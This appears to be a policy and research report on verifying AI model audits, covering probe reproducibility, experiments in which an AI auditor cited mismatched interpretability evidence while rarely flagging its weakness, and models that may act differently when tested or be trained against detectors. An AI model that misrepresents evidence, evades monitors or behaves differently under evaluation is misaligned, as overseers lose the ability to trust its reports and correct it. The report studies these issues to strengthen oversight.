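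Someone without access to the model could still recalculate the AUROC, the number of lies caught and the number of false alarms from the published scores. This would reveal an arithmetic error or a threshold changed after the fact, but not a mistake in extracting the activations.

The developer has reasons to hold back the rest. Exact layer numbers reveal something about the model's design, the fitted probe could help someone evade it, and a published test set might end up in the next model's training data. A second auditor would need all three under a confidentiality agreement, along with an interface that accepts new conversations and returns activations from the chosen layer. The control with random weights also requires someone to run a second network of the same design. If the auditor can't do that, the developer would have to, and the report should disclose that the developer ran the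 control.

None of these restrictions apply to open models. An auditor could publish a complete report on one of the four models that Goyal and colleagues used, with the probe and all the data, and invite others to repeat the analysis. That would test the form before anyone had to negotiate access to a commercial model.

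## Whether readers can tell good internal evidence from bad

An internal-mechanism report can do harm if readers cite it for things it doesn't show, even if a second auditor can reproduce every number in it. Those readers include auditors, regulators and language models, since evaluators such as METR already delegate much of their reading to AI agents. The closest direct test is an experiment Yoo published in July 2026, in which a language model wrote audit reports and people scored them. Nobody is known to have run the same test on human auditors, but several experiments have measured how much people trust other kinds of explanation of a model.

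### An experiment with 600 audit reports

Yoo took 60 passages from AGORA, a collection of AI laws and governance documents that includes the EU AI Act and Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms. For each passage, an AI auditor (Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model) wrote a structured report. Each report had to identify the issues, the parties and their obligations, quote supporting text from the passage, cite evidence entries and note any uncertainty.

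The auditor always had the passage and the same instructions, and only the accompanying evidence changed. There were ten versions:

- the passage with no further evidence
- "surface" evidence, meaning up to five sentences picked from the passage because they contained words such as "risk" or "compliance"
- five packages that each used a single kind of internal evidence, such as sparse autoencoder (SAE) features or logit lens readings
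- a package combining the internal evidence
- a hybrid of the surface evidence and that combined package
- a mismatched package, with internal evidence that belonged to a different passage

The internal evidence came from another small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. Each entry carried a caveat.

Human reviewers scored 240 of the 600 reports, covering all 60 passages under four of the ten versions. Before seeing any report, they wrote a brief on what a correct reading of each passage should contain. They then scored the reports from 1 to 5:

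| Evidence given to the auditor | Correctness | Link to the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal, combined | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Surface and internal (hybrid) | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal, from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Replacing surface evidence with internal evidence barely changed correctness, probably because the auditor could work out the answer from the passage. But it weakened the link between the report's claims and the text in 53 of 60 cases, which makes a report harder to check. The misuse scores exaggerate the contrast a little, because reports based on surface evidence had no internal evidence to misuse and could hardly have scored worse than 1.

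The hybrid package produced the most useful reports. It beat surface evidence in 17 cases and lost in 3. Yoo calls this a promising sign but not proof, because the hybrid package averaged about 23 entries and the surface package about 3. One Chinese passage required inspectors to maintain confidentiality and let anyone file a complaint. The auditor concentrated on confidentiality when it had only internal evidence. It covered both rules when it had the hybrid package, but it had also found both with surface evidence alone.

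### Evidence from the wrong passage

The auditor did not know that the mismatched evidence belonged to another passage, and it cited that evidence nearly as often as the correct internal evidence. Its reports averaged 9.65 citations with mismatched evidence, 10.13 with correct internal evidence, and 3.87 with surface evidence. Reviewers gave all 60 reports written with mismatched evidence the worst possible score for misuse.

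Thirty-nine of those 60 reports nevertheless scored 4 out of 5 for correctness. Only 3 of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak, and only one named an internal tool. A supervisor who knew the law could read such a report, agree with its conclusion and assume the citations were sound. The risk is probably greater in a model safety audit, because the supervisor has no legal text to check the conclusion against.

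Mismatched evidence also made the reports worse, lowering average correctness by about a point compared with surface evidence. In one case, the auditor was reading an exception in the EU AI Act under which some systems do not count as high-risk. With mismatched evidence, it missed part of the rule that systems that profile people always count as high-risk.

### Readable labels and a narrow causal signal

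The auditor preferred evidence that was easy to read. Given the combined internal package, it cited 93.2 per cent of the SAE entries, which had short labels such as "transparency" or "accountability", but only 33.9 per cent of the logit lens entries and 3.1 per cent of the steering entries. When the evidence was mismatched, it still cited 95.9 per cent of the SAE entries. The agents in AuditBench, by contrast, often failed to follow up good clues from their tools.

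Yoo then used activation patching to look for places in Gemma 2 2B that influenced its answers to questions about policy. This was a separate check, and the auditor never saw its results. It used 60 short two-choice questions, half about whether a text creates a duty and half about who holds authority. Each question came in an original and an altered version. The test measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer patching restored in the altered version:

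R = (m_patched − m_altered) / (m_original − m_altered)

Here m is the model's log-probability for the right answer minus its log-probability for the wrong one. R is 0 if patching has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the preference.

For questions about duties, patching the last token restored about 20 per cent of the preference at layer 7 and 14 per cent at layer 8. Both were above the threshold of about 9 per cent, which came from patching random places. The result held when the two answers swapped places, but no layer passed the threshold under a different prompt wording. For questions about authority, nothing passed under the main wording, even though the model answered those questions more accurately (96 per cent against 80). The model must compute those answers somehow, so the failure to find a location doesn't mean that no mechanism exists.

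The main patching results rest on only six pairs of prompts per kind of question, and the 95 per cent interval for layer 7 runs from 3 to 40 per cent. The questions also differed from the 60 passages, so the check can't show that any label in the reports was false. Still, the gap between the two kinds of evidence was large. The auditor freely cited labels that suggested a broad grasp of policy, while the causal test found one weak signal that depended on the wording. Yoo thinks this signal had more to do with producing the answer than with a stable mechanism for handling duties.

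### Whether a stronger AI reader would do better

The experiment provides only limited evidence about real audits. Both models were small, and only one AI auditor was tested. The auditor read policy texts, and a small model's activations are at best a weak guide to what a law means. In a safety audit, the activations would come from the model being audited and could be much more relevant. The human scores were also imprecise. In a check on 20 of the passages, two reviewers gave the same correctness score only 48 per cent of the time, so the difference between 4.60 and 4.68 means little. They agreed much more on misuse.

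A more capable model might be harder to mislead. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) gave two larger models SAE evidence about clinical trials and asked whether each trial would finish or stop early. Each piece of evidence listed a concept in the trial's plan and how strongly it had been associated with either outcome in past trials. Correct evidence raised deepseek-v4-flash's accuracy from 61.0 to 71.2 per cent and GPT-5.6-terra's from 62.9 to 70.8 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent.

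Shen then reversed the direction of every entry, so that a concept associated with stopping early appeared to favour completion. In the main experiment, deepseek-v4-flash's accuracy was 18.2 points lower than with no evidence. In the set-up used to compare the two models, it lost 8.1 points, whereas GPT-5.6-terra scored 63.7 or 59.8 depending on the final step, so the false evidence changed its accuracy little. The stronger model may have been less affected because its knowledge of clinical trials helped it reject the false evidence. It would have less relevant knowledge if the evidence concerned an unfamiliar feature in another model's activations.

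Strong readers can be misled too. Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretability tools did not help Claude Opus 4.8 predict a model's behaviour, even though the tools' output changed its predictions. Some outputs improved the predictions, but others missed the relevant information or suggested the wrong answer. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak AI readers predict what the models would do but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

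An accurate explanation can also be falsely reassuring. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to judge forecasts of a household's electricity use. For some judgements, the models also received a written explanation of which inputs had driven the forecast. They estimated the size of the forecast's error correctly 47.9 per cent of the time with the right explanation, 45.8 per cent with one written for another forecast, and 45.0 per cent with none. The models were slightly more confident with either kind of explanation than with none.

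In another test, the researchers made the forecasts unreliable by corrupting the inputs. The judges caught 30 per cent of the unreliable forecasts when they saw no explanation and only 15 per cent when they saw one. The explanations correctly described how the corrupted inputs had produced the forecast, but didn't mention that the inputs made no sense for the season. The same could happen with a finding about a language model's internals, since an accurate account of how the model reached an answer doesn't show that the answer is right or safe.

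### How people respond to explanations

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the nearest human parallel, an experiment in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients from X-rays with help from an AI model. Half also saw heatmaps of the areas the model had relied on. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was about 73 per cent. A reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them.

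Deliberately biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. One of these models rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The heatmaps showed that the model was relying on the wrong features, but they did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy. However, the clinicians' job was to diagnose a patient, and an auditor looking for signs of bias might have paid more attention to the heatmaps.

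He, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran a much smaller test in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. In ten cases, they scrambled the explanations of an AI system's insulin advice without telling the eight clinicians who received them. The benefit of explanations shrank or reversed, especially for junior doctors.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested people who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't check the answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates, 25 for each condition, and showed each person eight hard science and maths problems with an AI model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for judging the answers correctly.

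| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

One-sided arguments made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. People were equally accurate overall with two-sided arguments and with the full written reasoning, so Palod and colleagues go too far in concluding that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Each condition also had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a seven-point difference could easily be due to chance.

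In 83 per cent of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 per cent for the full reasoning. But a different model had written those arguments after seeing the answer. Auditors could similarly mistake fluent sentences from an activation decoder for an accurate account of how a model reached its answer.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations made people rely more on wrong answers. People relied on them less when given clickable sources or when they noticed inconsistencies in the explanation.

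### What the design of a report can change

A mismatched control is the best-supported precaution. Before relying on a report that an AI model drafted, an auditor could have the model draft it again with internal evidence from a different finding. If the model cites the wrong evidence just as readily, the citations in the original are little reason to think its evidence is relevant. This is easy to do with an AI model, which can repeat the task many times. To test human readers, an audit firm could add a few false entries to a practice file and see who catches them. The false entries should concern a similar subject to the real ones, because rejecting an obviously absurd entry takes little skill.

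The number of citations should not count as a sign of quality, since wrong evidence was cited almost as often as right evidence. Feature names need checking before they reach the reader. Shen had one language model name 11,082 SAE features and another try to identify the texts that activated each feature from its name alone. Only 1,772 names (16 per cent) passed. Given only names that had passed, deepseek-v4-flash did no better (an average change of −0.7 points), but it gained 10.6 points when each name came with the measured direction and strength of the feature's link to the outcome. Each entry in an internal-mechanism report should therefore state what the feature predicts and how well, along with its name.

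Reports should also show behavioural evidence beside the internal evidence meant to explain it. In Yoo's experiment, the hybrid reports kept almost the same link to the passage as those based on surface evidence, but the reports based on internal evidence alone did not. A model audit could print a test transcript with the probe's reading next to each reply. Shorter packages may also help. Larger ones were associated with more misuse (a rank correlation of 0.455) but not with greater usefulness, though they also differed in the kind of evidence they contained. Yoo suggests testing a size-capped hybrid package, and another in which the surface evidence is right and the internal evidence is wrong.

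More caveats are unlikely to be enough, because the entries in that experiment already had caveats and the auditor still misused the evidence. A specific reason to doubt the finding, placed where the reader will see it, may work better. In the specimen report on a lie-detecting probe, the excellent main result is two rows above the poor results on unfamiliar kinds of lie. A hurried reader might stop at the main result, so the two belong in the same row.

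## How a report could mislead and how auditors could check it

Auditors can use shuffled labels to detect a weak method and mismatched evidence to detect a careless reader. Neither test helps much if the developer supplies evidence that is accurate but unrepresentative, or that comes from a different model, so auditors also need to check where the evidence came from.

### Favourable results and flattering explanations

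A developer that runs many tests and publishes only the best result will overstate how well its detector works, even if it invents nothing. Suppose a probe's true catch rate is half of all lies, and the developer tries it on 20 separate sets of 100 lies. Chance alone gives the results a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so the best of the 20 would be about 59 per cent on average.

Leaving out whole categories of tests can mislead readers much more. A developer could omit the kinds of lie on which the specimen report's probe did badly and still report every other test truthfully. Developers can help by stating in advance which tests they will run and afterwards how many they ran, but only someone with access to their records can confirm the number.

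A developer can similarly choose among explanations. Méloux and colleagues found that many explanations can fit a small network perfectly, so the developer could pick the most flattering one and report its accuracy honestly. Researchers use the term "fairwashing" for manipulating audit evidence to make a system look fair. For example, a bank might explain its loan decisions by applicants' incomes when their postcodes, which can stand in for race, predict the same decisions equally well. An auditor can propose and test a rival explanation, in this case by changing only the postcode and seeing whether the decision changes.

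### Findings about a different model

A finding can also be accurate for the audited model but not for the one customers use. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways in which the model behind a commercial service might differ from the advertised one. The provider could switch to a smaller model when demand is high, store the weights at lower precision, cut off part of a long conversation or allow less reasoning. Customers can't detect occasional substitutions from the text they receive. Each change saves money, so a provider could make it without intending to deceive an auditor.

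Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that an outside evaluator can't confirm that the model it tested is the one customers get. Small differences between the two models may matter more for internal evidence than for behavioural evidence. A change in precision that leaves most answers the same still alters the activations, so a probe's threshold may no longer be right.

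### Detectors used in training

Detectors can lose accuracy when developers optimise models against them, but this does not always happen. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained three open models against probes and then fitted new probes from scratch. On test examples similar to those used for fitting, the new probes had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the scores for the original models.

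A report should state whether the developer used the detector, or one like it, during training. If it did, the auditor should fit a new detector on data the developer has not seen.

### An experiment with swapped answers

Goyal and colleagues tested whether auditors could spot one kind of dishonesty, in which a developer is asked for a model's response to one input but returns its response to another. They trained 1,500 small classifiers on artificial data, each making a yes-or-no prediction from five numbers. Half the responses given to the auditor were honest and half were swapped, and a swap always reversed the prediction. The auditor's probe had to distinguish honest responses from swapped ones on classifiers it had not been trained on.

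| What the auditor could see | Effect on AUROC |
|---|---|
| The prediction alone | About 0.50, which is chance |
| Also the raw score behind the prediction | +0.08 |
| Also the last hidden layer | +0.06 |
| Also the middle hidden layer | Almost none |
| Also the first hidden layer | +0.05 |

With the prediction alone, neither more queries nor a larger probe helped, because a yes or no doesn't reveal which input produced it. The gains in the table are averages over all the data amounts and probe sizes tested. Together they raise the AUROC to about 0.69, so the average auditor with full access would still have made many mistakes. More queries stopped helping much after about 100 per classifier.

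Goyal and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer, which is closest to the input, keeps information about the input that later layers lose. In their lie-detection experiment, the layer closest to the output gave most of the benefit. A company that exported only that layer would withhold the first layer, which helps with swapped inputs.

These numbers can't be applied directly to language models, because a written answer usually contains clues to the question, so a reader might notice a crude swap without seeing any activations. The experiment also assumed that the activations were genuine but came from the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues think a developer would find it harder to fake the activations of many layers than to change an output, but that auditors would need a sophisticated probe and many samples to detect the fakes. Auditors who can run the model themselves don't have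 to rely on activations sent by the developer.

### Fixing the model version

The easiest check uses a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, which is a short string that a program computes from the weights file. Any change to the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same string. The developer should hand over the fingerprint before it learns what the tests will be, so that it can't prepare a special version of the model for them. It should also hand over fingerprints of the system prompt and settings, which affect the activations too.

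The auditor later computes the fingerprint of the file loaded for the tests. A match proves that this is the file the developer committed to, without revealing the weights. The auditor has to compute the fingerprint or watch it being computed, because a developer could otherwise repeat the earlier fingerprint. A match doesn't show that customers get their replies from the same file, or that the model is safe. Even for a very large model with a one-terabyte file, computing the fingerprint takes just over eight minutes at two gigabytes a second.

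### Inputs and tests that the developer did not choose

Once the version is fixed, the auditor should choose the inputs so that the result can't be due to the developer's selection, although it may still reflect the auditor's blind spots. If the inputs must come from the developer's records, such as past conversations, the developer can first provide a fingerprint of the complete set, and the auditor can then draw a random sample. This stops the developer from replacing inconvenient records after the draw, but it doesn't reveal records that were missing from the start. For example, Anthropic's first search for security incidents left out a set of transcripts.

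Auditors gain little by choosing the inputs if the developer has already seen them. Test questions circulate, and a developer may train on them unintentionally. Auditors can guard against this by holding some tests back until the developer has finalised both the model and the detector. A good result then shows that the developer did not tune either one to those questions. The developer might still have tuned them to that kind of test, and the model may recognise the new questions as a test.

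A withheld test also stops being secret once the auditor sends it through an interface that the developer can log. The only computing needed is to run the questions. Most of the expense is the time experts must spend writing new ones for each audit.

### Rerunning tests in a secure environment

Auditors want to keep their tests secret and developers want to keep their weights secret, so the tests need to run somewhere that protects both. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, recommend combining technical safeguards (such as secure enclaves), physical safeguards (such as on-site work under strict protocols) and legal safeguards (such as confidentiality agreements). They considered on-site evaluation preferable but not yet feasible. OpenAI's embedded pilots suggest that it now is feasible, at least for a few organisations.

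A secure enclave is hardware that isolates a program from the computer's owner and signs a statement of what ran. The developer loads the weights, the auditor loads the test program, and only the agreed results come out. If the hardware works as intended, the signed statement proves that this program produced these results from the weights with the agreed fingerprint. Song objects that the method works only on certain processors and requires everyone to trust the chip maker's keys and software and the chip's resistance to attack. A rerun takes about as much computing as the original test, plus staff time to set up the environment.

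Even without tampering, two runs may not match exactly. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains that the results of ordinary floating-point arithmetic can vary with factors such as how many requests a processor handles together. If one token comes out differently, the rest of the reply can change. An auditor checking a probe can avoid most of this variation by feeding the recorded conversation back into the model instead of generating a new reply. The readings should then agree within a small tolerance, which the parties can set by repeating a few runs known to be untampered.

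Comparing activations can also reveal whether someone has changed the model. MATS, a research training programme, lists work on Activation-DiFR, a method that compares compact summaries of activations. Using only two output tokens, it detected with an AUROC above 0.999 that weights had been compressed to 4 bits. According to Song, checks of this kind require the weights, the full text the model received and the random seed. An auditor with white-box access, unlike a customer, could have all of these.

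Auditors can rerun a random sample of a report's results instead of all of them. If a share σ of the results is false, the chance that a sample of k includes at least one false result is 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. When 1 per cent are false, 300 reruns give a 95 per cent chance. But auditors need access to the model to rerun anything. Goyal and colleagues point out that the outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face could not query the main model involved.

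### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret data behind it. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, designed an audit around such proofs because they thought developers and the public could rarely agree on an auditor to trust with trade secrets. It has four steps:

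1. The developer publishes fingerprints of its training data and weights.
2. It publishes a proof that training on this data produced these weights.
3. An outsider requests a calculation, such as a check for copyrighted images in the training data.
4. The developer does the calculation privately, then publishes the answer and a proof that it used the data and weights from the first step.

Anyone can check a proof in about 10 milliseconds without learning anything about the data or weights except the answer. Producing the proofs costs far more. For a small film-recommendation model, an audit of whether the system had unfairly pushed an item down its rankings cost $0.42 for a rough estimate and $10.59 for a more precise one. A copyright audit of a collection of flower photographs cost $108. Testing how a change to the recommendation model would alter its results cost $8,456 because it required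 proofs of two training runs.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their method reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against someone who tampers with the data. The method also can't show that a calculation is useful. If an outsider asks for a lie probe's score on 500 prompts, a proof can establish that the score is correct, but the probe may still miss kinds of lie that the prompts don't include.

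### What proofs cost for large language models

Proofs are now possible for much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a given response came from it. Solberg's Sable does something similar for open models.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token | Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion parameters |
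| Cost relative to running the model | About 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | About 17 seconds | About 19 seconds |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |

The two overheads use different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. With either overhead, proving every reply from a popular service would be very expensive, but an audit needs far fewer proofs. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one high-end GPU. At that rate, proofs for 2,500 conversations of 1,024 tokens, the number in the specimen report's test set, would take about six and a half hours. A model with more active parameters would take longer.

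According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default covers only one token, the most likely next one. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Sable covers whole replies and how the model sampled them, but it suits only open models, because about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reveal a model's weights.

Both systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, which changes the model slightly. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the standard version at 86.3 per cent of positions. A proof would cover what customers receive only if the provider served them the whole-number version. Song's FlashProve-Next is meant to avoid this by checking random samples of the ordinary computation. Its default settings give a weaker guarantee because they allow errors in just under half of the computation.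 Its published tests mostly use small models.

An auditor would still have to trust the software. FlashProve's developers wrote a machine-checked proof that its protocol is sound, but Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the protocol and the running code all match. Auditors would also be relying on software from a company whose models they examine, though Anthropic has released the code for others to inspect.

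These systems prove what a model produced, but an internal-mechanism report would need proof of a probe's reading. The extra calculation is small, but someone would have to add it to the system. Proving how a model was trained is a separate problem, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues have solved for small models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes a method for large language models. An auditor who wants to know whether a leading developer trained its model against a detector still has to rely on records and interviews.

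### Lessons from vehicle emissions

Apollo Research bases many of its principles for embedded evaluation on auditing practice in other high-stakes industries. Vehicle emissions testing is a useful comparison because carmakers supply much of the evidence about their own vehicles. In the US, they test most new models themselves and send the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which repeats only some of the tests.

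In 2014 Hyundai and Kia agreed to pay a $100 million penalty after the US government accused them of understating the greenhouse gas emissions of about 1.2 million vehicles. The government alleged, among other things, that they had chosen favourable results from many tests instead of averaging them. A rule requiring them to report every test would have made this harder, but only if someone had checked their records.

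A language model with evaluation awareness might behave differently when tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. The cars' software recognised laboratory tests and ran the emissions controls fully only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would have reproduced the clean result without revealing the problem. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments.

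In response, the EPA said it would add tests without telling carmakers what they were, and the European Union made on-road testing compulsory for new models from 2017. An AI auditor could similarly open an ordinary customer account, send some of the audit's prompts without warning, and compare the replies with those of the fingerprinted model. A large difference would suggest that the service uses a different model or different settings.

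This would check only the model's behaviour. Nobody outside the developer can read a commercial model's activations without the developer's help, whereas anyone with the right instruments can measure a car's exhaust. A false claim about a probe might therefore go undetected for much longer than Volkswagen's false emissions figures did.

Good independent measurements did not settle the Volkswagen case on their own. The university researchers published their results in May 2014, but the company offered technical explanations for more than a year. It admitted what the software did in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel cars without a satisfactory explanation.

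## What access and evidence current rules and agreements provide for

An auditor who wants to rerun a probe or check a model's fingerprint needs permission, which can come from a contract, a voluntary agreement or a law. As of December 2026, none of the main laws and agreements guarantees outsiders access to a model's weights or activations, and none requires a report on the model's internal mechanisms. But several are broad enough for an auditor to request that access, and some impose other duties that a finding about internals could help a developer meet.

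### Three levels of access to a model

Developers and evaluators have no common terms for the access evaluators are given, so their arrangements are hard to compare. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | What it supports | When it might be suitable |
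|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: inputs and outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | Basic assurance and the discovery of some vulnerabilities | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also some internal data, such as token probabilities or activations | Substantial | More targeted tests, which bring out more of the model's abilities | A significant jump in capabilities |
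| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients and fine-tuning | Comprehensive | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Black-box access can still give evaluators more than customers get. A developer might provide a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse harmful requests, and switch off the separate safety filters. Evaluators can then estimate how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards and how much the filters contribute to safety. This addresses one of Casper and colleagues' complaints about black-box audits, that the auditor can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter.

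An auditor would need at least AL2 access to produce a finding about a model's internals, and AL2 would be enough only if the developer exports activations as well as token probabilities. The auditor could then fit a probe, but steering and activation patching need AL3. A claim that an internal state causes a behaviour would therefore need more access than a claim that a probe can detect that state.

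Time also limits what evaluators can do. Charnock and colleagues describe arrangements that range from no testing before release to more than 20 business days, and note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with white-box access for three days might learn less about a model's internals than one who had exported activations for a month, since good controls take many runs. Evaluators need access to the version they tested even after the developer has replaced it, or nobody can repeat the work.

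### Four levels of confidence in an audit

Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the conclusions can support | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information that the company provides | Claims about a particular system | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier developers |
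| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less on the company's statements | Claims about risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, with checks on the full range of systems and procedures | The same claims with greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose a dishonest company | Ruling out any deception that would materially affect the result | Not yet feasible |

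Brundage and colleagues want auditors to receive internals, training records, governance records and staff interviews in proportion to the audit's scope and the confidence it aims for. No level therefore comes with a fixed amount of access to a model's internals. For example, an audit of whether thieves could steal the weights might reach a high level without the auditors examining any activations.

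An evaluator could also have AL3 access but give only AAL-1 assurance, for example by spending a week with one model's weights but taking the company's word that customers use the same model. The conclusion about the product would then depend on an unchecked statement. A developer's own internal-mechanism report gives even less assurance. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun at least some of the report's tests. An AAL-4 auditor would have to rule out that the developer had swapped the model or hidden unfavourable results, and fingerprints, secure reruns and zero-knowledge proofs each solve only part of that problem.

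### Risks of wider access

Developers have good reasons to hesitate before giving evaluators deep access to their models. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters learns how to get past them, and a leak of that knowledge would help attackers. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack. Even token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture, according to research that Charnock and colleagues cite. The few organisations with enough expertise work at several companies, so their evaluators might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

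Charnock and colleagues collect safeguards, many of them already in use in other industries:

- **Technical:** an interface that lets evaluators run white-box tools without copying the weights, encrypted file transfer, and logs of who opened which files.
- **Legal:** confidentiality agreements, engagement letters and agreed rules for testing.
- **Limits on each person's access:** accounts that expire automatically, access only to what a role requires, and a division of duties so that no single evaluator sees everything.
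- **Physical:** rooms for reading documents on site, escorts, background checks, and a ban on wireless connections for outside devices.

All of this takes staff time, and the employees who know how to set it up may be busy with a release. A standard contract and one employee who coordinates the visit would reduce the burden. Some technical safeguards are also awkward to use. Secure enclaves, for example, still require everyone involved to be online at once.

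Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits of wider access may outweigh these drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for outside assessments that no law requires. Evaluators in those assessments have often had only black-box access, so the companies' participation shows that they find limited access worthwhile but is weak evidence for white-box access. The argument from other industries is stronger, because banks and drug makers routinely let inspectors read sensitive material under such restrictions.

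### European Union

The EU AI Act contains the strongest right of inspection now in force, but it belongs to a regulator. Under Article 92, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when the developer's documents are not enough to establish it. The Commission can request source code and access to the model through an interface or other suitable technical means. Article 92 does not mention weights or activations, although an interface that returns activations would seem to be a suitable technical means. Since 2 August 2026, a developer that refuses access has risked a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

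The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The regulator, not the developer, would then choose the third-party auditor, which would remove one of the main weaknesses of the embedded pilots at OpenAI. The experts could also pick the prompts and the method. But the power is meant for particular doubts about particular models, not for regular inspections of every model.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers routine outside evaluation. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds no qualified evaluator. They must give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time.

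The Code accepts best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods, as appropriate. Charnock and colleagues believe that these correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. If they are right, a signatory could offer only black-box access and still comply, at least when the risk is low. They add that the standards may change. If several leading developers began to give evaluators activations routinely, other signatories would find it harder to call anything less the state of the art. Voluntary pilots could therefore raise what the Code requires in practice without an amendment.

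The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art protocols and to document the results. A report on a model's internal mechanisms could form part of that documentation, but it could not replace adversarial testing, which the Act explicitly requires.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and states how far outside evaluators took part. A developer can meet that last requirement by stating that none did. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York, whose RAISE Act is similar, has a clear mechanism for checking that developers follow their frameworks.

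Illinois will require some AI developers to have an independent audit every year under SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies it from 2028 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result.

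The Act gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work. It defines "model weight" but does not use the term in the clause on auditors' access, so a developer could argue that "materials" means only documents. An auditor could reply that checking a framework that relies on a result from activations requires access to activations. No court has had to decide this yet. The developer may also forbid auditors to copy or remove materials, restrict their notes and require them to work on its premises. Restrictions on notes could prevent an auditor from recording the layer, threshold and prompts that a second auditor would need to repeat the check.

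NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* calls the audit relatively modest because it checks only whether a developer follows its own framework, not the model's abilities or the adequacy of its safeguards. If a developer promises in its framework that staff will run a probe for evaluation awareness before each release, the auditor would confirm that they ran it but would not assess whether it detects anything useful. A developer could make the audit easier by promising less, although it would have to publish its reasons for any material change to the framework.

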